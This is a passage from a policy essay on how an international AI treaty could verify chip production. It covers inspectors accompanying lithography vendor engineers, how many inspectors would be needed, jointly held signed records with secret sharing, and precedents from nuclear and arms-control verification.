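Before anyone leaves, the inspectors, the engineer and a fab manager complete a joint report of a page or two. Each signs it, but a signature means only that the person has read it. Similarly, chemical weapons inspectors give the host their preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing, and the host's representative countersigns to show that he has taken note. The joint report goes to the treaty body, with copies for the host state and the vendor but not the vendor's home state.

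Suppose the counter shows 2 million exposures but the fab declared 1.6 million. The manager says the other 400,000 were tests, the engineer thinks that is far too many, and the inspectors are unsure. They do not have to settle the matter on the spot. The report records the count, which everyone accepts, and each person writes an explanation that the others may not change. The inspectors put a numbered seal on the cover of the machine's computer so that nobody can replace the computer unnoticed. The treaty body then has ten days to send specialists, who can compare the count with the fab's purchases of light-sensitive film.

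### Managed access and the right to refuse an inspector

The fab's right to cover equipment comes from managed access, a set of rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Any party to the convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory. The host state must admit the inspectors unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against the request within 12 hours. But the host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

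No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments have rehearsed managed access in exercises but have little experience using it with a host that is hiding something.

Managed access suits a fab fairly well, because the inspectors mostly need one number from one machine and do not need to see the etching tools next to it. However, a fab that could cover any equipment could hide an undeclared lithography machine. A variant of the convention's random choice would reduce this risk. On each visit, the inspectors could pick two covered machines, and the fab would have to show enough of each to prove that it was not a lithography machine.

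Under the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, the IAEA also needs the host state's consent to each inspector. According to the IAEA rules on designating inspectors, the host has 30 days to answer and can still object to someone it accepted earlier. If the host objects, the agency must propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's head can take the matter to its board.

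A host can use its right to refuse inspectors to exclude those who know most. In June 2024 the IAEA's board asked Iran to "reverse its withdrawal of the designations of several experienced Agency inspectors" (IAEA 2025). An AI treaty body would probably have only a few dozen people who understood immersion lithography, so a host could badly weaken its inspections by refusing ten of them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot remove a listed inspector from a team once it has received notice of the inspection. An AI treaty could copy that rule and let each party refuse a fixed number of inspectors a year without giving reasons. The same limits would apply to governments that wanted to keep Chinese inspectors out of their fabs.

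### The Russian-built centrifuge plant in China

China has already worked with a foreign supplier and an international inspectorate to monitor a sensitive plant. In 1993 Russia contracted to build a uranium enrichment plant at Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, and finished the two planned parts by 1998. The plant spins uranium gas in linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades, to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that Russia was delivering the plant ready to run, without transferring the technology. The people who understood the centrifuges best therefore worked for the supplier.

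Standard Western inspection methods did not suit this plant. Its flexible piping would let an operator route gas around any monitor the inspectors installed (Bukharin 2004, *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*). Its steel pipes also made enrichment monitors less effective (Laughter 2009, *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*). Unannounced inspections, which European operators accept, would not have worked because the country was so large and the site so far from the inspectors' base.

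Russia, China and the IAEA devised an approach together in the Tripartite Enrichment Project. It aimed to detect highly enriched uranium, more low-enriched uranium than China had declared, and missing uranium. Outside the cascade hall, inspectors would check records and account for the uranium cylinders that came in and went out. Inside, they would examine the equipment, take dust samples, and monitor the flow and enrichment of the gas. One of the instruments, a sampling filter, seems to be named after a Russian expert on the project. To protect the supplier's secrets, covers hid some sensitive equipment, though not the centrifuges, and the Russian atomic ministry signed a confidentiality agreement with its Chinese counterpart.

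According to Laughter, the parties eventually adopted routine inspections with uranium accounts, modified dust sampling, and a calculation of how much enrichment work the plant had done. If the centrifuges could have done much more work than the declared uranium required, the inspectors would ask what the centrifuges had been doing the rest of the time. A treaty body would compare a fab's declared wafers with its machines' exposures in the same way.

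The project is good evidence that China will let a supplier help design inspections of a plant on its territory. It is weaker evidence about accompanied visits, since the inspectors' findings did not depend on Russian engineers' reports. The stakes were also low, because China already had nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's annual safeguards statement (2024), the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily, at selected facilities. The IAEA gave the Chinese plants low priority for the same reason. In 2001 it lacked the money to design the flow and enrichment monitor for Hanzhong, and it did not inspect a second Russian-built plant at Lanzhou. Under an AI treaty, by contrast, advanced Chinese fabs would be a top priority, and China would have more to lose from what inspectors found.

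The supplier also knew only its own machines. By 2018 China's state nuclear company had added centrifuges of its own design at Hanzhong, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant* (2018). ASML's engineers would similarly be of little help with Aishengna's machines.

Suppliers can also disagree among themselves. In the early 1980s, six countries that were developing centrifuges worked out common inspection methods with the IAEA and Euratom. Three of them, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco and struggled to agree on a position. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, which draws on government documents, recounts that by late 1981 the British and Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal for the plant at Almelo. A lithography machine contains Dutch, German, American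 and Japanese technology, so several governments might want a say in what an inspector could see.

### How the visits could go wrong

A vendor engineer who wanted to protect a customer could skip a screen, rush through it or explain away an odd reading, and an inspector who did not know the machine might never notice. Even with vendor staff present, inspectors therefore need enough technical knowledge of their own to recognize when they should ask to see a screen again.

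Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the engineer saw on earlier, unaccompanied visits. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly talk to employees in person, in case a state stops whistleblowers from getting in touch. The inspectors could interview the engineer in private for ten minutes after every accompanied visit, so that an interview would not mark him as an informer. But ASML's engineers in China would still be subject to Chinese espionage and secrets laws, and many would probably say as little as possible.

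An inspector might also be a spy. Covers, printed forms and confiscated phones limit what he can take out of the building, but he can still remember how many machines he passed and who made them. If China thought an exact exposure count was too sensitive, the form could record only whether the count was within the declared limit. Britain agreed to a similar arrangement at Urenco's plant in Capenhurst, where a monitor sends the IAEA a daily message that shows only whether enrichment is within the declared range. If the message indicates a problem, an inspector has to visit the plant to find out why.

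Equipment is a bigger worry after UNSCOM, whose inspectors apparently did not know that their radio gear contained hidden antennas. Under this design the inspectors bring no electronics, but the vendor's engineer still brings a laptop and spare parts. The inspectors could partly protect the host by checking that the engineer copied only the files the repair required, but they could not track those files once they reached Veldhoven.

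A host state could delay a visit with many excuses, from visa problems to a contaminated cleanroom. Iran shows how long delays can last. The IAEA aims to detect within a month if a state diverts roughly enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The IAEA (2025) reported that on 30 July 2025, some weeks after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, it told Iran that its check was overdue. *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reported that inspectors were still waiting eleven months later. Iran had meanwhile let them visit less sensitive places, such as the Bushehr power plant. War is an extreme cause of delay, but a host could also use selective access in peacetime to appear cooperative.

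Accompanied visits have an advantage over ordinary inspections because the fab wants the engineer to come. If the treaty barred the engineer from starting work before the inspectors arrived, the fab would lose production during any delay. A machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour loses 6,000 exposures each day it is idle. But this pressure works only on a fab that needs a repair. A fab with something to hide could put off maintenance or hire a Chinese repair company. The treaty would therefore need a maximum interval between visits, perhaps 90 days, after which the inspectors could enter without the vendor and read the counter themselves.

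The inspectors would also need the right to enter without the vendor if a home state banned servicing, as the MATCH Act would let Washington do in the listed fabs. Otherwise, the US Commerce Department could end the treaty body's access to a Chinese fab by refusing ASML a licence, and China would be under suspicion even though it had complied fully.

Even if inspectors had a separate right of entry, a ban would leave them with worse evidence. Chinese companies would try to keep the machines running with substitute parts. If they replaced the computer that held the exposure count, the count might restart from zero, and nobody from ASML would be there to say whether the replacement had been necessary.

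### Inspectors who go without the vendor

Inspectors working alone would not need to know any of ASML's secrets to carry out the counts and searches that Baker and Wasil and colleagues propose. They would have more trouble checking the inside of a machine. They might not be able to open its service screens or tell whether somebody had reset its counter. They might also miss an upgrade that let an old model work as fast as a new one, and so underestimate how much the fab could produce.

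Former vendor staff could supply much of this knowledge. A retired ASML engineer would know which files record a reset and how long a given repair usually takes. His knowledge would go out of date as models changed, though more slowly for DUV machines, which fabs keep for many years. ASML would have to release him from his confidentiality agreements, and the treaty body would have to make him sell any ASML shares. China might still suspect him of being loyal to ASML. Washington might worry that some candidates were loyal to China, because former ASML engineers helped to build China's EUV prototype.

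Chinese engineers have run these machines for years, and some have repaired them for ASML's Chinese subsidiary. The United States would not trust these engineers to inspect SMIC, because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the security services. But they would be well qualified to inspect fabs in South Korea or the United States, where China would want inspectors it trusted. The treaty body would also need Chinese engineers to teach its other inspectors about Aishengna's machines, which hardly anyone outside China knows.

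The treaty body could also train its own experts. Urenco has turned a retired enrichment plant at Capenhurst into a training and testing site for nuclear inspectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center*. Urenco says the centre will also help develop new verification technology. The treaty body could buy a used immersion DUV machine and ask ASML to teach inspectors on it. Inspectors trained before a dispute would not have to rely on the vendor's explanations during one.

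ASML might not agree to reveal much to inspectors. Laughter reports that after Australia closed its centrifuge programme in 1983, it denied the IAEA access to the dismantled parts to protect proprietary technology, and later granted only limited access. Australia did this even though it had helped design the international inspection methods for centrifuge plants and had no weapons programme to hide.

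### How many inspectors it would take

The number of inspectors depends on how often engineers visit and how long each visit takes. Suppose the treaty covers 400 immersion DUV machines in 40 Chinese fabs. These numbers, and the following ones, are assumptions chosen for the sake of the example and do not come from ASML:

- Each machine gets 12 service visits a year, so there are 4,800 visits.
- Two inspectors attend each visit.
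- A visit takes each inspector four days, two at the fab and two for travel and paperwork.
- An inspector has 160 days a year for visits, after leave, training and office work.

Accompanying every visit would take 4,800 × 2 × 4 = 38,400 inspector-days a year. Dividing by 160 gives 240 inspectors.

That would be a large operation. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2023 IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear sites on slightly more than 3,000 verifications. That is under five days each, compared with eight inspector-days for a visit in the example. If the inspectors lived close enough to the fabs to save a day per visit, 180 inspectors would be enough. But China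 would probably insist on equal monitoring of foreign fabs, which could make the total several times larger.

Vendors often have engineers at large fabs every day, so the treaty would have to define which jobs counted as a visit, such as any work that involved opening the machine or changing its software.

The treaty body could save most of the cost by attending a random sample of visits, on the same principle as the back-checks in Gujarat. The table shows the chance that inspectors would attend at least one visit in a year to a fab's misused machines, assuming the treaty body draws lots separately for each visit.

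| Share of visits accompanied | Visits a year | Inspectors needed | Chance of attending at least once, one misused machine (12 visits) | Chance of attending at least once, three misused machines (36 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 4,800 | 240 | 100% | 100% |
| **20%** | 960 | 48 | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| **10%** | 480 | 24 | 72% | 98% |
| **5%** | 240 | 12 | 46% | 84% |

A formula from Baker gives the sample needed for a chosen chance of success:

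number to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the chance of success that the treaty body wants, M is the number of visits to misused machines and N is the total number of visits. For a 90% chance with one misused machine, M is 12 and N is 4,800, so the treaty body would need 46 inspectors to attend about 920 visits. With three misused machines, it would need 15 or 16 inspectors to attend about 306 visits.

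Inspectors who attend a visit to a misused machine may still not detect the misuse. Accompanying a sample of visits works well for checking a counter that keeps a running total of exposures, because one accurate reading includes every exposure since the last. If an engineer had reported false totals from unaccompanied visits, inspectors would find out at the next accompanied one, unless someone had altered the counter. Sampling works poorly for things that leave no trace, such as a crate of undeclared parts that was in the fab for an afternoon, because a 10% sample gives inspectors only a 10% chance of being there that day.

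If the inspectors only needed to read counters, they could do it more cheaply without the vendor. Two inspectors could visit each of the 40 fabs four times a year and read the counters on about ten machines each trip. At five days per trip, this would take 1,600 inspector-days a year, or ten inspectors. They would need to be able to read the counters themselves, either on a display that ASML added to each machine or on a service screen that ASML had taught them to open.

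Accompanying the vendor is worth the extra cost mainly when the engineer does work that could interrupt the running total, such as replacing the machine's computer or resetting its counter. If 5% of visits involved such work, 12 inspectors could attend them all. An engineer could disguise a reset as routine maintenance, so the treaty body would also have to attend a random sample of the other visits. Attending a tenth of those would take another 23 inspectors, bringing the total to about 45, including the ten who read counters.

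## Data held jointly by the parties

An inspector who accompanies an engineer sees a machine's counter only a few times a year. Between visits, the vendor and the fab keep the records, and whoever controls a record alone can misuse it. ASML could read a Chinese fab's output figures and pass them to Washington, as SWIFT passed bank messages to the US Treasury. It could also change a figure to protect a customer, or withhold a record on its home government's orders. Joint holding divides control over each record among several parties, so that none of them can read, change or withhold it alone.

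### One record, from the machine to the treaty body

Suppose the immersion DUV machine in Shanghai, whose counter shows 2 million exposures, has a device attached that writes a short record every midnight containing the serial number, the date and the running total. Assume for now that the total is correct.

The device first signs the record. A digital signature is a string of numbers that the device computes from the record and a secret number, its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record. If somebody alters one digit, the check fails, and nobody can compute a new signature without the private key. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has developed sensors that work this way. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a system in which each sensor signs its own data, numbers its messages in sequence,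 and destroys its private key if someone breaks into its case. The numbering exposes withheld records, because if message 213 comes right after 211, the recipient can tell that 212 is missing.

Some older systems use one secret key both to sign and to check records, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. That may be tolerable between two parties, but a larger group could not tell who had written a record. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 Sandia paper, therefore recommends public keys for treaties with many members.

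If ASML built the signing device, it might keep a copy of the private key. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons of Sandia proposed that each party add its own signature to the data with equipment it supplied itself. Each party then has to trust only its own equipment, and a forger would need the cooperation of every party.

Next, the device commits to the record with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data by a standard formula. The same record always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different record that matches. The device sends the fingerprint to the treaty body, China, the United States and ASML within minutes. They cannot read the record from it, but they will all notice if anyone later produces an altered version. The device has to add a long random number to the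 record before it computes the fingerprint, because otherwise an ordinary computer could try the few million plausible exposure counts and find the one that matched.

The device then encrypts the record and stores copies in Shanghai, in Geneva and with ASML, so that no single holder can destroy it. Chinese data-export rules might still apply to an encrypted copy, which is one reason to keep the records in China. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes that approach for AI data centres. Confidential data never leave the building, even encrypted. The other side receives only signed hashes, and can later pick records at random and have them examined in a secure room on site. The fab could still destroy a record under this arrangement, but the hash would prove that it had existed.

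Finally, the treaty body receives an agreed summary, such as the fab's total exposures for the quarter or a statement that the total is within the limit. The host may want to check what it is releasing. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, a device that American developers designed for this purpose. The box confirms that data came from genuine sensors, signs the data and gives them to the host, which can black out parts before sending them on. The monitor can still tell that the rest is authentic. A fab could use such a device to hide fault codes while leaving the exposure count visible.

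### Three holders and one key

The parties still have to decide who can open an encrypted record. Secret sharing lets them split the key into shares so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The device picks a random number, say 17, and uses it as the slope of a line:

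y = 42 + 17x

ASML gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 59. China, as the host state, gets the value at x = 2, which is 76, and the treaty body gets the value at x = 3, which is 93. The device then erases the key.

Two points determine a line, so ASML and the treaty body can combine theirs to find a slope of (93 − 59) ÷ 2 = 17 and a starting value of 59 − 17 = 42. One holder alone cannot work out the key, because a single point lies on lines with every possible starting value. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

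Suppose the fab declared 1.6 million exposures and the treaty body suspects a higher figure. China refuses to open the record, but ASML agrees, so the treaty body can still open it and see the 2 million exposures recorded there. If the declaration had been accurate and ASML had refused for fear of losing its Chinese sales, China could have supplied the second share and cleared the fab.

But any two holders can also open a record for a bad reason.

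| Pair | What the two could do together | Who would object most |
|---|---|---|
| **ASML and the treaty body** | Read a fab's records without telling China. A court order to ASML and one spy in Geneva could achieve the same. | China |
| **ASML and China** | Read the records before inspectors ask for them and prepare an explanation. | The United States |
| **China and the treaty body** | Read a machine's technical data without ASML, and perhaps pass them to Aishengna. | ASML and the Dutch government |

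No two holders could change a record undetected, because the others have its fingerprint. But any two can keep a record closed by refusing to open it. If China refused, it could threaten ASML's sales to make ASML also refuse, leaving the treaty body with only its own share, which can't open the record by itself.

Requiring all three shares would prevent any pair from opening a record in secret, but it would give each holder a veto. China could refuse to open anything embarrassing. ASML could refuse too, and the American or Dutch government might be able to order it to refuse. If the treaty body lost its share, nobody could open the record again.

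If a record has n holders and opening it takes t of them, then reading it improperly takes t colluders and blocking access takes n − t + 1 refusers. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of holders, making collusion harder makes blocking easier. With three holders, a threshold of two requires two colluders or two refusers, while a threshold of three requires three colluders but only one refuser. With five holders and a threshold of three, it takes three to do either. Extra holders help only if they are independent. If Washington can compel ASML to hand over its share, giving one share to each effectively gives the United States two.

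If China blocked a record, the treaty body could presume a violation, as it could with a blocked report. That presumption would be unfair if ASML refused, because Washington could make an innocent fab look guilty by forbidding ASML to cooperate. A better compromise would be to set different thresholds for different data. Any two holders could open an exposure count, but all three would have to agree to open a detailed fault log, which is more valuable to a competitor and less useful to an inspector.

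### The test-ban network

The largest working system of shared monitoring data belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Its designers planned 16 laboratories and a worldwide network of 321 stations to detect explosions through seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles, according to *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which gives member states both the raw data and its own analysis. Within hours of a suspected test, they all receive its location, time, depth and magnitude, according to *International Data Centre* by CTBTO, the organisation that runs the system.

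No country has to accept the analysis done in Vienna. Many examine the same signals at their own national data centres, and CTBTO (2026) reports that it helped to establish two more in 2025.

The host state usually operates the stations on its territory, so the other members need protection against tampering. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the precautions. The equipment sits in a locked vault or building with a switch that reports any intrusion. The station signs its data, and both the Vienna centre and the national centres can check the signatures. If a signature fails, the Vienna centre does not use the data to detect events. Commands to a station, such as an order to recalibrate, also need a valid signature.

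Signatures are not the only defence, because analysts also compare each seismic station's signals with those of the others. A host that faked one station's data to hide an explosion would have to explain why stations in neighbouring countries had recorded it. A lithography machine's data cannot be cross-checked this way, because nobody outside the fab can detect a wafer being exposed.

The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and Baker knows of no major failure. But hosts have withheld data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data for days. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary. They were right, because the treaty has never taken effect.

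China's stations also stopped sending data in 2018 and resumed in August 2019. The US State Department cited interruptions of this kind in 2020, when it raised concerns about activity at China's nuclear test site. The missing data gave American officials a reason to suspect that China had tested a weapon, but did not show that it had. A chip treaty would therefore need to make transmission compulsory from the first day and define how long a machine may go without transmitting before inspectors can visit.

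Countries can share all their recordings of earthquakes and explosions because seismic data contain few commercial secrets. A fab's raw data contain many, so parties to a chip treaty would have to share fingerprints and summaries instead. The treaty should also avoid depending on one centre, which *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), another Sandia paper, identified as a potential single point of failure in the test-ban network.

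### Open Skies and ABACC

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph military sites. Representatives of the observed country flew along, and that country received a copy of the images. Any other member could buy a copy. A small country without satellites could therefore examine the same evidence as the United States, and the observed country could see what the others had learned about it.

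Members of the Open Skies Treaty inspected and certified the aircraft and cameras together, and limited image resolution to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Certification could become political, as it did in September 2018, when the United States refused to approve a Russian aircraft with a new digital camera, then reversed its decision about a week later.

The United States withdrew from the treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to promise in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to Washington. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, and it left in December 2021. If a chip treaty gave records to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, China would probably ask whether they would pass those records to the United States.

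Argentina and Brazil share access to nuclear plants instead of images. Both had run secret nuclear programmes during decades of rivalry, and in 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that neither was making weapons. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. Most work for their own country's nuclear authorities, and ABACC borrows them for each mission. The two governments have an equal say in running the agency. They give it their accounts of nuclear material, which it forwards to the IAEA. The IAEA also inspects the plants, often with the same instruments, and draws its own conclusions.

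ABACC's inspectors have a stake in the result because they work for Brazil and Argentina, the two states that need reassurance. This is acceptable because each country inspects the other and the IAEA provides a third opinion. But the rivalry between them had already faded when ABACC began its work, and neither country was trying to hold back the other's industry. Chinese and American inspectors would start from a much worse relationship.

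### A signed record can still be false

Secret sharing and signatures protect a record after the device has written it, but they cannot correct a device that writes the wrong number. In 1988, Simmons explicitly assumed that a system for acquiring the data already existed and dealt only with tampering after that. If a machine makes 2 million exposures but the device records 1.6 million, the signed record will still pass every check.

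According to Baldwin (2016), in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, the designers of an unattended instrument must do more than make it sign its output. They must also secure the instrument itself, control its surroundings, perhaps authenticate the signals that go into it, and have the whole system tested for weaknesses before anyone relies on it. A fab that could not forge a signature might instead feed the signing device a false signal.

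AI companies face a similar problem when they have to prove which model they are running. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an operator could secretly swap the model, and its logs would still be intact and correctly signed while describing a system that was not running. The paper proposes using hardware-generated evidence that the operator cannot rewrite.

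ASML writes the software for its lithography machines, so it decides what they count as an exposure and whether test wafers are included, and an update could change either. Washington could therefore suspect that the machines undercount exposures, and Beijing that they overcount them. Reading the software would help only if inspectors could also prove that the machine was running the version they had read.

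In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The regulators' instruments worked correctly, but they measured lower emissions than the cars produced in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by putting their own instruments on cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A treaty body could likewise measure a lithography machine during normal production, with equipment that the vendor's software cannot detect or influence.

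### The dilemma over equipment

Somebody has to supply that equipment, and both sides have to trust it. Arms-control engineers call the host's checks that it does not collect secret information certification, and the inspector's checks that its readings are genuine authentication. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, describes both as making sure that the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

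Brotz argues that the parties should treat whoever last had sole control of a device as its supplier. By that rule, a fab that buys an ordinary commercial counter and keeps it in a cupboard overnight becomes the counter's supplier. ASML is the supplier of a counter inside one of its machines until the engineer leaves, after which the fab is.

Each side would like to inspect the device in private just before use, but they cannot both go last. The inspector could dismantle the device and add a transmitter, or the host could add a switch that makes it read low. Inspectors also can't freely test a device that measures secrets, because a full test would reveal the secrets.

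Even the signatures can leak information. Many signature schemes, including the one the test-ban stations use, need a fresh random number for each signature. Whoever chooses that number can hide a few bits of information in the signature, which will look random to everyone else. Simmons pointed out this danger when the United States and the Soviet Union were considering sensors that would report how many missiles a site held but not where they were. A counter in a fab could use the same method to reveal which product was on the machine, sending one bit a day.

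### Joint design and random selection

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that lets neither side inspect last. It would work as follows for a wafer counter:

1. China and the treaty body design the counter together, and neither may include a part that the other does not understand.
2. China examines ten finished copies and certifies that they are safe to use in the fab.
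3. The treaty body chooses one at random to install and three to take home. The parties lock up the rest as spares under a joint seal.
4. The treaty body takes its three copies apart and compares them with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen counter in the fab and start using it.

China cannot tell in advance which of the ten copies will go into the fab. If it has doctored two of them, there is about a 13% chance that the treaty body installs a doctored copy and finds nothing wrong with the three it takes apart, and a 53% chance that the body catches China. Doctoring two copies gives a cheater the best chance of success, compared with 10% for one copy and only 6% for five.

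These figures assume that the treaty body recognises a doctored copy when it sees one, and that nobody tampers with the chosen counter on its way to the machine. Random selection does not protect against a flaw in the design, since all ten copies would contain it. MacArthur and colleagues admit that experts do not understand well how random selection works in practice, and that nobody has thoroughly studied which tests a host could allow on site. They also assume that both governments want the agreement to work. If one government joined only to gain time, it could spend years objecting to every design.

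Countries have rehearsed some of these steps. Britain and Norway jointly built an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object but displays only whether it passes an agreed test. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that they continued to develop it between 2010 and 2015, and that participants in related inspection exercises included Russian students. In June 2022 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States tried out a signing sensor, supplied by a partner country, in an American nuclear weapons plant. All four countries were friendly, so these trials tested the procedures more than they tested trust between the parties.

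Chinese specialists also know this field. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) presented the ideas of certification and authentication at a joint meeting of Chinese and American arms-control scientists in Beijing.

### Sensors that do not depend on the vendor

The treaty body could avoid much of the argument about ASML's software by counting wafers outside the machine. Off-chip sensors serve the same purpose in AI data centres, where inspectors could use them to estimate what a chip has been doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such sensors are unnecessary if everyone trusts the counters on the chip.

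In most fabs, a robot passes each wafer to the lithography machine from a neighbouring tool that coats and develops the film. A beam of light across the opening between the two machines could count the wafers. The neighbouring tool often comes from Tokyo Electron and keeps its own record, which would give the treaty body a third figure from a different company. Agreement among all three would be strong evidence, but China might not regard the companies as independent of each other, because Japan and the Netherlands are both American allies.

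A light-beam counter could be simple enough for both sides to understand completely. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding instrument, built without any software. It fires neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within agreed time windows, which reveals whether certain isotopes are present. The electronics consist of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the sensitive signal. A row of lights shows the final count in binary. The instrument distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium that stood in for a fake.

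A wafer counter with 23 such lights could count to more than 8 million, enough for over four years of production at 2 million exposures a year. It would have no memory to hide a production schedule in and no radio to send one with.

Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out rules for certifying the parts, and their solution does not cover the detector, the power supply or the cables. In a fab, the equivalent weakness would be the opening, because technicians might load wafers by another route. Inspectors would need to seal the machine's other doors.

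A counter without software also can't sign anything, but the two kinds of device could compensate for each other's faults. The signed records would arrive every night, and inspectors would read the lights four times a year. If the lights had advanced by 500,000 since the last visit but the signed records added up to 400,000, the treaty body would know that one of them was wrong.

### Hardware that both sides might trust

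Several recent projects try to build a trusted monitor out of hardware because their designers doubt that governments can find a trusted organisation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that every major power trusted, and proposes attaching a device to each AI chip instead. The design would be public so any government could examine it, and the enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a determined state. Cankaya thinks governments are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to hold out against foreign states, "let alone their own governments". He is writing about makers of computer hardware and software, but the same concern applies to ASML.

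A public design does not prove that a particular chip follows it. A factory could add a hidden circuit that no practical inspection would find. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available defences and concludes that no single one gives enough protection between a chip's design and the end of its manufacture. It recommends several layers of checks and neutral third-party authorities to verify them, which again requires finding someone neutral. Scher and Thiergart likewise call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

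The most promising alternative doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway for all the traffic that enters or leaves an AI data centre. The inspecting side's processor computes a hash of the traffic and sends it out through an optical fibre. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light, gives the data centre's owner a copy of everything on that fibre. The owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

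When the gateway needs a random number, the two sides generate it together. Each sends the other a commitment to a number of its own, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can choose the result, because each had to commit before seeing the other's number. The same method would prevent a wafer counter from hiding messages in its signatures.

For lithography, the splitter would let China record every signal that a foreign counter sent to Geneva. The United States and China could also each install a light-beam counter, one behind the other. Each country would trust its own counter and watch the other's output. This arrangement would fit the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which supports separate American and Chinese verification.

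The gateway exists only as a design, with a software simulation of part of it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They want security specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. The design does not rule out a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power line. A wafer counter would be easier to secure than a data centre, because someone could hide a message in the billions of words a data centre sends out each day. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford planned to publish its first hardware design in late 2026, but that work also concerns AI computing, not chipmaking machines.

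Random checks would keep the workload manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If 400 machines each produced one record a day, the treaty body would receive 146,000 a year and need to examine about 2% of them. It would still need the light-beam counts or another independent source to tell false records from true ones.

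Some mismatches will have innocent causes. A robot may drop a wafer after it crosses the beam, a technician may run a cleaning cycle, or a stray particle may flip a bit in a memory chip. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the inspecting side treated every fault as cheating. He recommends testing the equipment first to learn how often it goes wrong, and agreeing on the steps that follow a mismatch. For a wafer counter, the parties could ignore differences of up to 0.5%, open the detailed record for anything larger, and send inspectors if the record did not explain the difference.
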